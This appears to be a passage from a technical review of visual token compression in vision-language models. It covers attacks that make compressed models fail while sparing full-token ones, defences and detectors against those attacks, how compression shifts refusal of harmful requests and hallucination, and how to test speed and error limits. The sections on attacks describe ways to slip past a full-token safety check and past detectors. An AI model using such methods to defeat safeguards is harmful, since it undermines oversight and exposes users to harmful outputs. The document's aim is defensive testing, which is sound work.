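On text-reading tasks, the images did most of their harm through compression. On three of the four sets of yes-or-no questions, they caused more errors that occurred even with all tokens than errors that occurred only under compression. On average across all three models and benchmarks, CIRA lowered accuracy by 9.6 points with compression and 5.4 points without it.

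The high compression-specific rate for Qwen3-VL on TextVQA also leaves out a larger problem. On clean images, the model scored 88.6% with all tokens but only 46.7% with VisionZip and 96 tokens. The rate covers only questions the model still answered correctly after compression, so testers should always report adversarial failures next to the losses on clean images.

### FATA and the need for a control

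FATA is also designed to avoid harming the full-token model. Its images shift the encoder's attention away from the patches that ranked highest on the clean image, while keeping the content of those patches' tokens similar. Yan and colleagues tested it on LLaVA-1.5 with their four sets of image-dependent questions and four compressors. The token budget was 32 or 64, depending on the compressor and the question set.

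The full-token model kept 96.3% of its clean accuracy, and the conditional failure rate was 22.1%. The first figure slightly understates the damage to full-token answers, since 5.3% of the answers that had been right became wrong. Some of the difference between that and the 3.7% loss in accuracy probably comes from answers that the altered image turned from wrong to right.

The accuracy gap between clean and altered images grew steadily with compression. Average accuracy was 3.5 points lower on the altered images with all 576 tokens, 9.3 points lower with 64 and 15.6 points lower with 16.

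A control in the same study makes the 22.1% harder to interpret. Images made only to preserve the tokens' content, with no attempt to redirect attention, still had a conditional failure rate of 14.5%, and their small changes may have accidentally swapped a few tokens near the cut-off. Redirecting attention added only about 8 percentage points on average, and it did not raise the rate at all for some combinations of compressor and question set.

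A tester needs a control to separate failures caused by the adversarial perturbation from general instability. The simplest is to add random noise with the same maximum size as the perturbation to each clean image and score the noisy image in the same four runs. If the conditional failure rate is 14% with noise and 22% with adversarial images, most of the failures on adversarial images come from general instability.

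FATA's conditional failure rates were much higher on two newer models. The rate was 46.4% on Qwen3.5-9B, where the full-token model kept 99.3% of its accuracy, and 40.4% on InternVL3.5-8B, where the full-token model kept 93.9%. But these tests used versions of FATA adapted to each model. For Qwen3.5, the researchers made the images using the correct answers, the whole model and approximations of the compressors. The higher rates therefore do not show that Qwen3.5 is more fragile than LLaVA.

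### One method, three very different scores

The first of the four methods, CAA, comes from Zhang and colleagues' security study. CAA alters unimportant parts of an image so that the language model ranks them above the important ones. Its main score is 47.61% in that study, 15.7% in Yan and colleagues' study and 3.24% in Li and colleagues' study.

| | CAA study | FATA study | CIRA study |
|---|---|---|---|
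| CAA's score | 47.61% | 15.7% | 3.24% |
| Measure | Compression sensitivity gap | Conditional failure rate | Compression-specific failure rate |
| Compressors | FastV, PyramidDrop, SparseVLM | VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge, FlowCut | VisionZip, VisPruner, PruMerge, FastV |
| Largest change to a colour value (scale of 0 to 255) | 32 | 2 | 4 |
| Questions | Only those that need the image | Only those that need the image | Random sample |

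The compression sensitivity gap is the share of clean-image accuracy that the full-token model keeps on altered images minus the share that the compressed model keeps. For LLaVA on POPE, altering the images lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 92.0% with all tokens and from 88.4% to 36.3% when FastV kept a fifth of them. The model kept 94.1% of its accuracy with all tokens and 41.1% under compression, a gap of 53 percentage points. Because the gap compares averages, it does not show which individual answers failed only under compression.

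The gap grew as the compressor kept fewer tokens. For LLaVA it was 29 points with half the tokens and 77 points with a tenth.

The choice of questions also raised the scores. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE fell to 6.1% under compression, although guessing "yes" or "no" would score about 50%. All the study's questions needed the image, so a model that loses the visual evidence and gives the answer it would have given without the image will be wrong almost every time. On an ordinary mix of questions, many such answers would be right.

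The difference in measures explains little of the gap between 15.7% and 3.24%. CAA caused few full-token failures in Li and colleagues' test (3.32%), so converting their 3.24% to a conditional rate raises it only to about 3.4%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the questions, budgets, compressors or the way each team ran CAA.

Access and compressor choice are also part of the explanation. Zhang and colleagues had full access to the model and made images for the layer and share of tokens that the compressor actually used. Li and colleagues gave CAA access to the question and the language model but reused the same images with every compressor. Three of their four compressors rank tokens in the vision encoder, which CAA does not target. But CAA's rate was only about 3% even with FastV, which uses the language model's ranking, so the much smaller permitted change to the image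 may have mattered more.

In Yan and colleagues' test, CAA harmed the full-token model more than the lightly compressed one, although the method is meant to spare the full-token model. On TextVQA, accuracy on CAA's images was 77.4% with all tokens but averaged 81.5% when compressors kept 192 tokens. CAA's 15.7% is also barely above the 14.5% in the control that did not target the ranking. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well CAA works when its designers run it.

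Results also depend on the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, CAA's average compression-specific rate was 3.24% on LLaVA-1.5 but about 36% on Qwen3-VL with TextVQA. An attack's score therefore applies to one combination of model, compressor, budget, questions and image changes. Testers can compare two systems only by running both under the same conditions.

### Defences that change the selection

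Li and colleagues tested a defence that runs the vision encoder on the original image and on three copies shifted by half a patch, lines up the four rankings, and keeps the tokens with the best average rank. Important patches usually keep a high rank when the image shifts slightly, but most of the patches that CIRA pushes up do not. With a budget of 32 tokens, 88% of the patches it pushed up reached the top 32 in only one of the four views.

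The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 with VisionZip, averaged over the three benchmarks. The "adapted" images come from a version of CIRA that accounts for all four views.

| Altered images | No defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| CIRA, all four budgets | 18.22% | 3.39% |
| CIRA, 32 tokens | 26.9% | 4.4% |
| Adapted CIRA, all four budgets | 17.04% | 12.70% |
| Adapted CIRA, 32 tokens | 30.0% | 22.0% |

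The defence removed over 80% of the compression-specific failures on the original images, but only about a quarter on images made with the defence in mind. The second result is the better guide to security, because an attacker who knows about a published defence can prepare for it. The defence still protects against images that nobody adapted, with little overhead. It changed average accuracy on clean images by at most about half a point, and it adds computation to the vision encoder but not to the language model.

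The CAGE study tested two other ways of making token selection harder to exploit. The first adds slight noise to the image several times and favours tokens whose attention stays stable. The second takes about twice as many top-ranked tokens as the budget allows, then keeps a random half of them. The table shows accuracy on VQAv2 with VisionZip.

| Tokens kept | Clean, no defence | CAGE, no defence | CAGE, stable tokens | CAGE, random half |
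|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74.5% | 49.4% | 48.2% | 50.7% |
| 128 | 72.1% | 45.1% | 50.0% | 47.6% |
| 64 | 69.3% | 43.0% | 48.4% | 46.6% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 42.7% | 45.5% | 42.8% |

When the model keeps all tokens, there is nothing to select, so the differences in the first row are probably chance variation of about a point. Choosing stable tokens raised accuracy by around 5 points at 64 and 128 tokens, which is larger than that variation but only about a fifth of the accuracy that CAGE removed. Random selection helped less, and not at all with 16 tokens.

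Zhang and colleagues warn that stable tokens often contain little useful information, so favouring them could reduce accuracy on clean images. In their own test, choosing stable tokens lowered it by only 1.5 points at most, and random selection by at most 0.6. They did not test either defence against images adapted to it, so the gains could shrink on such images, as they did for the shifted views.

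The CAA study tested removing suspicious parts of the image before the model processed it. Removing the regions that the model ranked highest cut the compression sensitivity gap from 57.6 points to 16.2, but it also lowered the compressed model's accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 65.5%, because those regions usually contain the evidence. Removing low-ranked or random regions preserved most of the clean accuracy but left a gap of at least 46.9 points. None of these options would suit a system that has to read documents.

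### Detecting altered images

An operator could instead try to reject altered images. The CAGE study found that its images spread the vision encoder's attention more evenly than clean ones do. A detector that added up the attention on the four most-attended patches caught 91% of CAGE's images and wrongly flagged 3% of clean ones. When the researchers set the threshold using VEAttack's images, the detector caught 93% but wrongly flagged 8%.

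Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 images are adversarial, the detector will catch about 91 of them and flag nearly 3,000 harmless ones. Rejecting every flagged image would mostly hurt ordinary users. Sending flagged images to the full-token model would be more practical, but it would help only when the attack leaves that model's answer unchanged, and CAGE's images often change it.

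Images that spare the full-token model are harder to detect. Yan and colleagues set three detectors to flag 5% of harmless images.

| Detector | FATA caught | CAA caught | CAGE caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in score after simple image transformations | 2.4% | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| Unusual encoder features | 13.4% | 46.8% | 64.7% |
| Activations at several stages of the model | 49.7% | 53.3% | 69.4% |

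The first detector needs the correct answer, so it could not run on real requests. The third performed best but still missed half of FATA's images. In their CAA study, Zhang and colleagues also found that detection was close to chance when it relied on changes in the full-token model's predictions, which CAA is designed to leave unchanged.

### How realistic the access is

The strongest CAA results require access to the complete model, the question and the compressor's settings. An outsider could have all three for an open model that runs with a published compressor and a known configuration, but would usually lack at least the compressor's settings for a private system.

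CAGE, CIRA and the original FATA require access only to the vision encoder. This is realistic for LLaVA-1.5, whose CLIP encoder anyone can download, and for other open models, but much less realistic for a commercial model whose encoder is secret. Li and colleagues made separate images for each model using that model's own encoder, and Yan and colleagues list attacks without encoder access as an open problem.

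The best evidence for attacks without access to the target model comes from a second version of CAA. Zhang and colleagues made images on one open model and tested them on another, without using the target's compression settings. The average compression sensitivity gap on POPE was 29.97%. But the changes were not subtle, because the attack added a border that covered about 30% of the patches and could take any colour. The images also reduced full-token accuracy by 11% to 19%. The researchers argue that such a border could pass for a natural margin. An automated system might miss it, but a person checking invoices or identity documents might well notice it.

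Repeatedly querying the target and watching its answers worked poorly. Two older methods of this kind, with 600 queries per image, produced gaps of at most 9.7 points. The researchers suggest that the answers are hard to learn from because each new change to the image also changes which tokens the compressor keeps.

An attacker who only wants wrong answers would do better with images that damage both the compressed and full-token models. In Yan and colleagues' test, the compressed model's overall error rate was 75.6% on CAGE's images and 30.4% on FATA's. Images that damage only the compressed model are most useful for getting past a check that uses the full-token model, such as a safety test before release or a second opinion on suspicious uploads. For a system without such a check, the compressed model's total error rate on altered images is the more relevant figure.

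The main experiments in all four studies pass the altered image directly to the model. In a deployed system, the image may first go through resizing, recompression or a phone camera, any of which could weaken a change of a few colour steps. This processing could also disturb the ranking in new ways, so a tester should send the altered images through the normal upload route rather than assume that the route removes the threat.

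Developers can run two adversarial tests and report them separately. A test with full access to the system shows how badly it could fail if its details leaked. A test limited to public components, such as a downloadable encoder, gives a better idea of what an outsider could do now. If only the full-access test produces many more failures than random noise, keeping the compressor's settings private offers some protection, but only until someone discovers them or finds images that cause failures without knowing them.

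## Testing refusals and hallucinations separately

A compressed model can keep its task accuracy but comply with harmful requests more often, or describe more objects that are not in the image. Ordinary task benchmarks miss both changes because they contain no requests that the model should refuse and few that call for an open-ended description. In studies from 2025 and 2026, compression made each behaviour worse in some systems and better in others, so a tester cannot assume that it will have either effect in a new system.

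### How refusal tests score a reply

Benchmarks of harmful requests pair an image with a text prompt and cover topics such as fraud, malware and physical harm. In most benchmarks, the harmful part is in the image, as writing or as a picture, and the text alone looks harmless. The model can refuse, comply, or misread the request and give an irrelevant reply.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about compression and measured different things. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, report harmful compliance, the share of requests that the model carried out, as judged by other language models. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, report the refusal rate, the share of replies that contain a phrase such as "I am sorry". They also had a language model judge whether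 each reply was a refusal. On 100 replies that people had labelled, the phrase method agreed with the labels 89% of the time, and the language model agreed 96% of the time.

The phrase count can miss most refusals. On HADES, a benchmark of 750 harmful image-text pairs, uncompressed Qwen2.5-VL used an apology phrase in 8.49% of its replies, but the judge counted 60.75% as refusals.

Misread requests need a separate category from refusals. A model that can no longer read a harmful request will not carry it out, which looks like an improvement if the tester counts only compliance. Wang and colleagues removed tokens at random and measured compliance on MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark covering 13 kinds of risk. Compliance stayed near 59% until they had removed 70% of the tokens, then fell to 52.18% at 90% and 34.92% at 99%, probably because the model could no longer see what the request was about.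 The judge that Gu and colleagues used scores misread requests separately from refusals.

### Selection methods that raised harmful compliance

Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with six compressors that select tokens, each removing 75% of the visual tokens. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over MM-SafetyBench, FigStep (harmful requests written in an image) and JailBreakV (where the harmful part is mainly in the text). The task score is an average over four ordinary benchmarks.

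| Compressor | Tokens removed | Harmful compliance | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 54.01% | 64.46 |
| Random removal | 75% | 52.73% | 63.02 |
| HiPrune | 75% | 59.83% | 63.25 |
| PruMerge | 75% | 61.88% | 61.06 |
| TRIM | 75% | 62.33% | 63.84 |
| SparseVLM | 75% | 62.73% | 61.78 |
| FitPrune | 75% | 63.14% | 64.26 |
| FasterVLM | 75% | 63.22% | 64.28 |
| LLaVA-MQT | 99.3% | 46.84% | 57.45 |
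| LLaVA-Mini | 99.8% | 31.98% | 64.60 |

FasterVLM, which ranks tokens by attention from the encoder's class token, is the clearest case. It lowered the task score by only 0.2 points but raised harmful compliance by 9.2 points. Removing the same number of tokens at random did not raise compliance, so the number removed does not explain the increase, which probably results from FasterVLM's choice of tokens.

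The evidence is weak for Wang and colleagues' conclusion that question-guided compressors do the most harm on average. The three question-guided methods (TRIM, SparseVLM and FitPrune) averaged 62.7%, and the other three averaged 61.6%. The highest single figure came from FasterVLM, which does not use the question.

LLaVA-MQT and LLaVA-Mini use learned queries to summarise the image in about four tokens and one token respectively. Their training differed from LLaVA-1.5's, and that alone could explain their low compliance, so the result does not show that this kind of compression is safer. LLaVA-MQT also scored 7 points lower on ordinary tasks, so it may have misread more of the requests. A fair comparison would need a model with the same training and more visual tokens.

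### The proposed cause

Wang and colleagues explain the increase by what happens to attention when background patches disappear. The attention weights on the visual tokens compete for a fixed total. Compressors tend to keep prominent objects and drop the background, and in these benchmarks the prominent objects often carry the harmful content. If S is the combined attention strength of the harmful tokens and N that of the harmless ones, the harmful share is

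ρ = S / (S + N)

Suppose S is 2 and N is 8, so that harmful tokens receive 20% of the attention. A compressor that keeps all the harmful tokens and removes three-quarters of the harmless ones reduces N to 2, and the harmful share rises to 50%. Removing three-quarters of all tokens at random reduces S to 0.5 and N to 2, so the share stays at 20%.

To test this, the researchers changed how sharply the model concentrates its attention without changing which tokens TRIM selected. They divided the attention scores for the image by a "temperature" before converting them to weights, so a higher temperature spreads the attention more evenly. When they lowered the temperature from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, harmful compliance on MM-SafetyBench rose from 58% to 65%.

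This is better evidence than a correlation because only the attention changed. But accuracy on ScienceQA ranged from 60% to 69% during the test. TRIM scores 69.5% at the normal temperature, so the low scores must come from higher temperatures. Compliance may therefore have fallen partly because the model understood less.

The other evidence is weaker. Removing the foreground cut compliance on MM-SafetyBench from 59.37% to 50.00%, which is unsurprising if the harmful content was in the foreground. Removing the background raised compliance to 65.87%, but this figure and the corresponding ScienceQA score are identical to TRIM's, so the result may not come from a separate experiment. Attention was more concentrated under all six selection methods than under random removal, as the explanation predicts, but FasterVLM had the second most even attention of the six and the highest compliance.

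### Safety-Aware Pruning

Wang and colleagues also propose a repair, Safety-Aware Pruning, which works in three steps:

1. Find the ten kept tokens that combine high attention from the text with a low similarity to the model's internal representation of a safety instruction.
2. Replace the lowest-scoring tenth of the kept tokens with randomly chosen tokens that the compressor had dropped.
3. Take 60% of the attention on the ten suspicious tokens and share it among the restored ones.

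The repair keeps the token budget the same. With TRIM, it raised the time per request from 55.9 to 57.2 milliseconds, compared with 94.3 without compression. Across the five compressors tested, it lowered average harmful compliance by 11 to 17 points, to between 44.8% and 50.2%, which is below the full-token model's 54.0%. Average task scores changed by at most 1.4 points, although three compressors lost more than 2 points on MM-Vet, a test of combined visual skills.

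Testing the steps separately gives only limited support to the idea that background tokens protect the model. With TRIM on MM-SafetyBench, restoring dropped tokens alone lowered compliance from 65.87% to 63.89%. Moving attention away from the suspicious tokens alone lowered it to 53.57%, and doing both lowered it to 52.78%. Most of the benefit therefore came from the attention step, which might also make an uncompressed model refuse more often.

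The reduction of "up to 62%" in the paper's abstract comes from an extended version that also adjusts the text prompt's tokens. With FasterVLM, this version lowered compliance on MM-SafetyBench from 72.02% to 10.32%, or about 62 percentage points. The results for this version include no task scores, so it may also have started refusing harmless requests.

### Removing misaligned tokens

In July 2026 Gu and colleagues reported that compression can make a model refuse more often. Their method, OOD-VTP, removes visual tokens that are poorly aligned with the text, on the theory that the language model handles such unfamiliar inputs unpredictably. It scores each visual token by the highest attention that token receives from any token in the second half of the text, then drops the tokens with the lowest scores. These are the refusal rates for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

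| Compressor | SafeBench | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.00% | 8.49% | 33.65% | 20.38% |
| FastV | 0.00% | 29.81% | 38.24% | 22.68% |
| PyramidDrop | 4.50% | 20.19% | 38.61% | 21.10% |
| OOD-VTP | 31.50% | 30.00% | 39.50% | 33.67% |

OOD-VTP raised the refusal rate on all three benchmarks. FastV also raised the average slightly, but refusals disappeared on SafeBench, where the harmful request is written on a plain background, and more than tripled on HADES. The judge's scores for FastV show the same split, with refusals falling from 20.25% to 3.50% on SafeBench and rising from 60.75% to 72.64% on HADES, while the average hardly moved. An operator whose users upload screenshots and scanned pages would want to know about the drop on SafeBench, which the average hides.

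OOD-VTP's own average is optimistic for a different reason, which is that Gu and colleagues tuned the method separately for each benchmark. They used 30% of each benchmark to choose the layer and the share of tokens to remove, then tested on the rest. They removed tokens at layer 13 for SafeBench, layer 2 for HADES and layer 11 for MM-SafetyBench. In deployment, requests don't come labelled with the benchmark they resemble, so the layer can't be chosen this way. When layer 14 was used for every request, the refusal rate on SafeBench was 30.50%, almost as good as with layer 13. On MM-SafetyBench it was only 35.58%, about 2 points above the uncompressed model. The comparison doesn't include HADES.

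Removing tokens also made the model worse at reading text. Its OCRBench score fell from 861 to 753 with 75% of the tokens removed. With 25% removed, the score was 855 and the refusal rate on SafeBench was 25.50%, still above the original 19.00%.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two teams' results disagree less when compared on the same requests. Both teams used SafeBench, the set of 500 requests that Wang and colleagues call FigStep, and both found that ordinary compressors weaken refusals on it. On LLaVA-1.5, five selection methods raised compliance from 51.6% to between 57% and 63%. On Qwen2.5-VL, FastV and PyramidDrop removed most or all of the refusals.

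The layer at which tokens are dropped seems to matter more than the rule used to score them. FastV and OOD-VTP both drop the tokens that receive little attention from the text. FastV normally does this after layer 2. When Gu and colleagues moved it to layers 13 to 17, its refusal rate on SafeBench rose from 0% to 29.5%, close to OOD-VTP's 32.5%. On HADES, OOD-VTP worked best at layer 2, where its refusal rate of 30.00% was nearly the same as FastV's 29.81%.

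Removing visual tokens later may help on SafeBench because by then the text tokens already contain information from the image, including what the request is. In one example, OOD-VTP removed most of the tokens covering a written request for forged certificates, and the model still named the forgery when it refused. Several of the compressors that Wang and colleagues tested instead remove tokens before the language model processes any input.

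Which tokens are removed also matters. When Gu and colleagues reversed their rule and removed the best-aligned tokens, the model refused far less often. Removing tokens at random gave a refusal rate between those of the two rules.

*SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) made LLaVA-1.5 itself much safer by removing tokens, so a different base model cannot be the whole explanation. At two early-middle layers, it removed the 10% of tokens least similar to a safety instruction. Harmful compliance fell from 51.0% to 3.8% on FigStep and from 52.3% to 3.1% on MM-SafetyBench, but the MM-Vet score fell from 30.3 to 24.5. Putting the tokens back after those layers raised the MM-Vet score to 32.3, with harmful compliance below 2%.

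That result is weak evidence about ordinary compression. Chen and colleagues also removed tokens from the text prompt, and their method, SafePTR, processes a safety instruction alongside the request. In their tests, a defence that used only such instructions lowered compliance on FigStep to 13%. SafePTR also saves no time, because it runs the full set of tokens in parallel.

Two results on MM-SafetyBench still conflict. The selection methods raised compliance by 6 to 13 points on LLaVA-1.5, while FastV raised the refusal rate by 4.6 points on Qwen2.5-VL. The models, compressors, layers and scores all differ, so it is not yet known which difference is responsible.

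### Running a refusal test

The tester sends each harmful request to the full-token model and the compressed model under the same matched conditions as before, and marks each reply as refusing, complying or misreading. The most important number is how many requests the full-token model refuses but the compressed model carries out. As with accuracy, the overall refusal rate can hide these cases, because new refusals of other requests offset them.

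Asking the compressed model what the image shows can help distinguish a refusal from a misreading. If the model cannot describe the request in the image, its harmless reply is not evidence of safety, because a slightly larger token budget could make the request legible again.

Results for writing, pictures and harmful text prompts belong in separate rows. The test also needs harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a question about a toy water gun, and refusing them should count against the system. Without them, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. Gu and colleagues found that a safety prompt called AdaShield raised Qwen2.5-VL's refusal rate on SafeBench from 19% to 72% but lowered its MME score from 2,295 to 2,242. Adding OOD-VTP raised the refusal rate to 93.8% and lowered the MME score to 2,200.

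If deliberate misuse is expected, the tests should also include harmful requests paired with adversarially altered images. Gu and colleagues tested images that an attacker had optimised with full knowledge of OOD-VTP's rule. Between 12% and 32% of these attacks succeeded, depending on how much the attacker could alter the image, compared with 58% to 66% against the undefended, uncompressed model.

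### Descriptions of absent objects

A hallucination, in this field, is a statement about the image that the image does not support. Researchers often test for it by asking for a detailed caption and comparing the objects in it with a list of what the photograph contains. The standard measure, CHAIR, has two forms:

CHAIR_S = captions that mention an absent object / all captions

CHAIR_I = mentions of absent objects / all mentions of objects

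Neither form penalises a model for leaving objects out, so the tester also needs recall, the share of the objects in the photograph that the caption mentions. *AgilePruner* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured all three on LLaVA-1.5-7B with 64 visual tokens. The last column gives the model's score on POPE's yes-or-no questions.

| Compressor | CHAIR_S | CHAIR_I | Recall | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
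| None | 51.0% | 13.9% | 78.7% | 85.9 |
| PruMerge+ | 45.2% | 15.6% | 66.7% | 75.7 |
| FasterVLM | 45.4% | 13.5% | 69.3% | 77.4 |
| VisPruner | 49.8% | 15.0% | 72.6% | 80.4 |
| DivPrune | 57.4% | 18.0% | 76.4% | 85.5 |

The three compressors that rely mainly on attention reduced hallucination as measured by CHAIR_S, while DivPrune, which selects for variety, increased it. POPE ranks the four compressors in the reverse order, probably because it also penalises a model for missing objects that are present, and the attention-based compressors miss more of them.

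Much of the apparent improvement in captions comes from mentioning fewer objects. If each object a model mentions has a 10% chance of being absent from the image, a caption with six objects has a 47% chance of containing at least one error, and a caption with four has a 34% chance. The model is no more reliable about any single object in the shorter caption. PruMerge+ fits this pattern, since fewer of its captions contained an error but a larger share of the objects they mentioned were absent.

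DivPrune's extra hallucinations seem to come from which tokens it keeps. When Baek and colleagues kept the budget at 64 tokens but replaced three-quarters of DivPrune's tokens with high-attention ones, CHAIR_S fell from 57.4% to 45.2% and CHAIR_I from 18.0% to 14.1%, while recall fell from 76.4% to 70.5%. They suggest that high-attention tokens carry more reliable information about the main objects.

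Compression can also reduce hallucination without much loss of detail if it happens late enough. In *PruneHal*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the model read the whole image, then removed the least-attended visual tokens in stages while it wrote the caption. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR_S fell from 44.6% to 35.2% and CHAIR_I from 12.5% to 10.0%, while a judge's rating of the captions' detail hardly changed (6.76 to 6.73). Removing the same maximum number of tokens at once, near the start of the caption, also reduced hallucination, but the rating fell to 6.36. *SeeMe* (2026), a paper on hallucination, describes the same trade-off in methods that suppress visual tokens, warning that suppressing too many can discard useful evidence.

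The effect was much smaller on Qwen-VL-7B, where CHAIR_S fell only from 53.6% to 52.4%. Sun and colleagues point out that POPE cannot measure this method's effect, because the model answers "yes" or "no" before the method removes any tokens.

Any single hallucination test can be misleading. Gu and colleagues compared compressors on Qwen2.5-VL using caption errors, POPE and HallusionBench. HallusionBench contains questions about visual illusions and about images that conflict with general knowledge.

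| Compressor | CHAIR_S (lower is better) | POPE accuracy | HallusionBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.43% | 84.36% | 59.73% |
| FastV | 22.57% | 78.60% | 53.49% |
| PyramidDrop | 16.86% | 80.14% | 56.46% |
| VTW | 14.57% | 65.39% | 43.54% |
| OOD-VTP | 15.43% | 85.03% | 60.48% |

VTW, which removes every visual token partway through the language model, has the best caption score and by far the worst results on both sets of questions. A tester who used only captions would have chosen it. On LLaVA-OneVision, VTW also made captions worse, raising CHAIR_S from 28.57% to 36.29%.

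OOD-VTP did well on all three tests with Qwen2.5-VL, but it again used different layers for captions (layer 6) and HallusionBench (layer 18). With the layer fixed at 14, its gain on HallusionBench shrank to 0.3 points. On LLaVA-OneVision, it improved captions but slightly lowered HallusionBench accuracy.

POPE can also miss a large drop in performance. In *Can Visual Input Be Compressed?*, using DivPrune to cut InternVL3-8B to 22.2% of its visual tokens barely changed its POPE score, from 90.3 to 90.2, but lowered its HallusionBench score from 49.8 to 42.6.

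A usable hallucination test therefore reports caption errors together with recall. It also separates false "yes" answers on POPE, which are hallucinations, from false "no" answers, which are omissions. Captions should have the same length limit in both runs, since a shorter caption has fewer chances to be wrong.

A compressor that reduces hallucination can still weaken refusals. Baek and colleagues found that FasterVLM with 128 tokens lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR_S hallucination score from 51.0% to 45.8%. Wang and colleagues tested it on the same model with 144 tokens, and it raised harmful compliance more than any other compressor they tried. Concentrating attention on the most prominent content may cause both effects. It could keep captions close to the main objects while making the model more likely to follow a harmful instruction displayed in that content.

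## Deciding whether the compressed model may be used

A compressed model is ready for use if it is measurably faster on the deployer's own servers and its extra errors stay within limits the deployer set before the test. Some compressors make a model slower, and a model that keeps 95% of its right answers can still get every question of the most important type wrong. If the model fails the test, the deployer can often still use compression by processing only the risky requests with all their visual tokens.

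### Measuring the speed that users get

Compression mostly shortens prefill, the stage in which the language model processes the input before writing its reply. *Delta-LLaVA* (2025) reports that cutting the visual tokens from 576 to 1 reduced computation by 81%, but the model wrote only 55% more tokens per second. Encoding the image and writing the reply took about as much computation as before.

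Two other studies show the same gap between computation saved and time saved. *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning for Vision Language Models* (2025) counts only prefill operations.

| Study | Model and tokens kept | Reduction in operations | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning* | LLaVA-1.5, 64 | 6.5 times | 2.2 times |
| *Object-Centric Vision Token Pruning* | LLaVA-NeXT, 160 | 17 times | 2.8 times |
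| *LearnPrunerV2* (2026) | LLaVA-NeXT, 160 | 9.7 times | 3.7 times |

The speedup also depends on the length of the replies. In the *LearnPrunerV2* test, prefill became 6.2 times faster and the overall speedup was 3.7. If the rest of the time did not change, prefill took about 87% of the original total. The test used POPE, whose answers are a single word. In an application that writes long replies and spends half its time on prefill, the same compressor would make the system only 1.7 times faster.

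The deployer therefore has to time complete requests with replies of realistic length. In the PAA-Bench study, Li and colleagues included the vision encoder, the language model and the compressor in both timings. They ran one request at a time, but a busy server usually processes several together, so the deployer should time requests at normal and peak load.

### The fastest setting that keeps enough right answers

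Speed and losses both depend on the token budget, so comparing two compressors at the same budget can mislead. Li and colleagues propose preservation-constrained speedup instead. They time each compressor at several settings, discard the settings that keep too few of the full-token model's right answers, and report the fastest one left. For a compressor M and a required share τ of right answers kept,

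PCS(M, τ) = the largest T_full / T(M, c) among settings c with preservation of at least τ

where T_full is the time with all tokens and T(M, c) is the time under compression. These are some of the results at 95% preservation.

| Model and benchmark | Compressor | Tokens kept | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | CDPruner | 16 of 576 | 1.98 times |
| LLaVA-1.5, POPE | DivPrune | 52 of 576 | 2.08 times |
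| LLaVA-NeXT, POPE | CDPruner | 44 of 2,250 | 4.37 times |
| LLaVA-NeXT, TextVQA | DivPrune | 2,199 of 2,310 | 0.81 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, TextVQA | SparseVLM | 167 of 750 | 1.23 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, TextVQA | VisionZip | 289 of 750 | 0.95 times |

On LLaVA-1.5, DivPrune kept more than three times as many tokens as CDPruner and was still slightly faster. VisionZip removed over 60% of Qwen3-VL's tokens but made the model slower than it was without pruning. Li and colleagues attribute such results to how long the compressor takes to choose tokens and how much of the model has already run when it removes them.

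Compression had little benefit on Qwen3-VL. At 95% preservation, the best compressor on each of four benchmarks gave a speedup of 1.15 to 1.47. On GQA, the best compressor's speedup was 1.18, compared with 1.17 for random token removal. A deployer with results like these may reasonably decide that compression isn't worth the extra errors.

A 95% preservation target allows the model to lose one in twenty of the answers it gets right with full tokens. If a system answers 9,000 of 10,000 daily requests correctly with full tokens, compression could turn as many as 450 of those answers wrong. The losses may also fall on one kind of request. If requests for account numbers make up 5% of the right answers, the model could get all of them wrong and still meet the target.

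The required share also affects which compressor is faster. On MMBench with LLaVA-1.5, SparseVLM was faster than DivPrune at 95% preservation (1.74 against 1.53), but DivPrune was faster at 90% (1.95 against 1.83). The deployer should therefore set the required share first, then look for the fastest setting that meets it.

The final test needs new items. If a tester tries twenty settings on the same items and picks the fastest one that passes, that setting may have passed by luck. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to adjust settings on one set of items and report results on another.

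### Separate limits for ordinary and grave errors

An ordinary error is one that somebody will probably notice and can easily correct, such as a wrong invoice date shown beside the scan. A grave error can do serious harm before anyone notices, such as a wrong bank account number on a payment. Each type needs its own limit, because the overall loss rate can be low even when the rate of grave errors is dangerous.

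Converting a loss rate into a number of incidents makes it easier to choose a limit. If a hospital uses the compressed model to read 5,000 medication labels a week, a loss rate of 0.1% would mean that it misreads about five labels a week that the full-token model would have read correctly. The hospital might decide that even one a week is too many.

The limit should apply to the highest loss rate that is still plausible after the test, not to the rate the tester happened to observe. When a test finds no losses at all, the rule of three gives this upper limit. If the true loss rate is p, the chance of seeing no losses in n independent items is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives

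(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No losses in 300 items therefore puts the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 items without a loss. This is a one-sided limit, so it is slightly lower than the top of the two-sided Wilson interval used earlier.

A single loss means that the tester needs many more items to support the same limit.

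| Losses found | Upper limit with 300 items | Items needed for a 1% limit | Items needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1.6% | About 470 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | 2.1% | About 630 | About 6,300 |

A rule that allows no losses will reject some good models. A model with a true loss rate of 0.01%, a tenth of a 0.1% limit, still has a 26% chance of at least one loss in 3,000 items. The tester can plan a larger test that allows one or two losses, but has to choose the test size and the number of allowed losses before seeing any results, because adding items until the model passes could let through a model that exceeds the limit.

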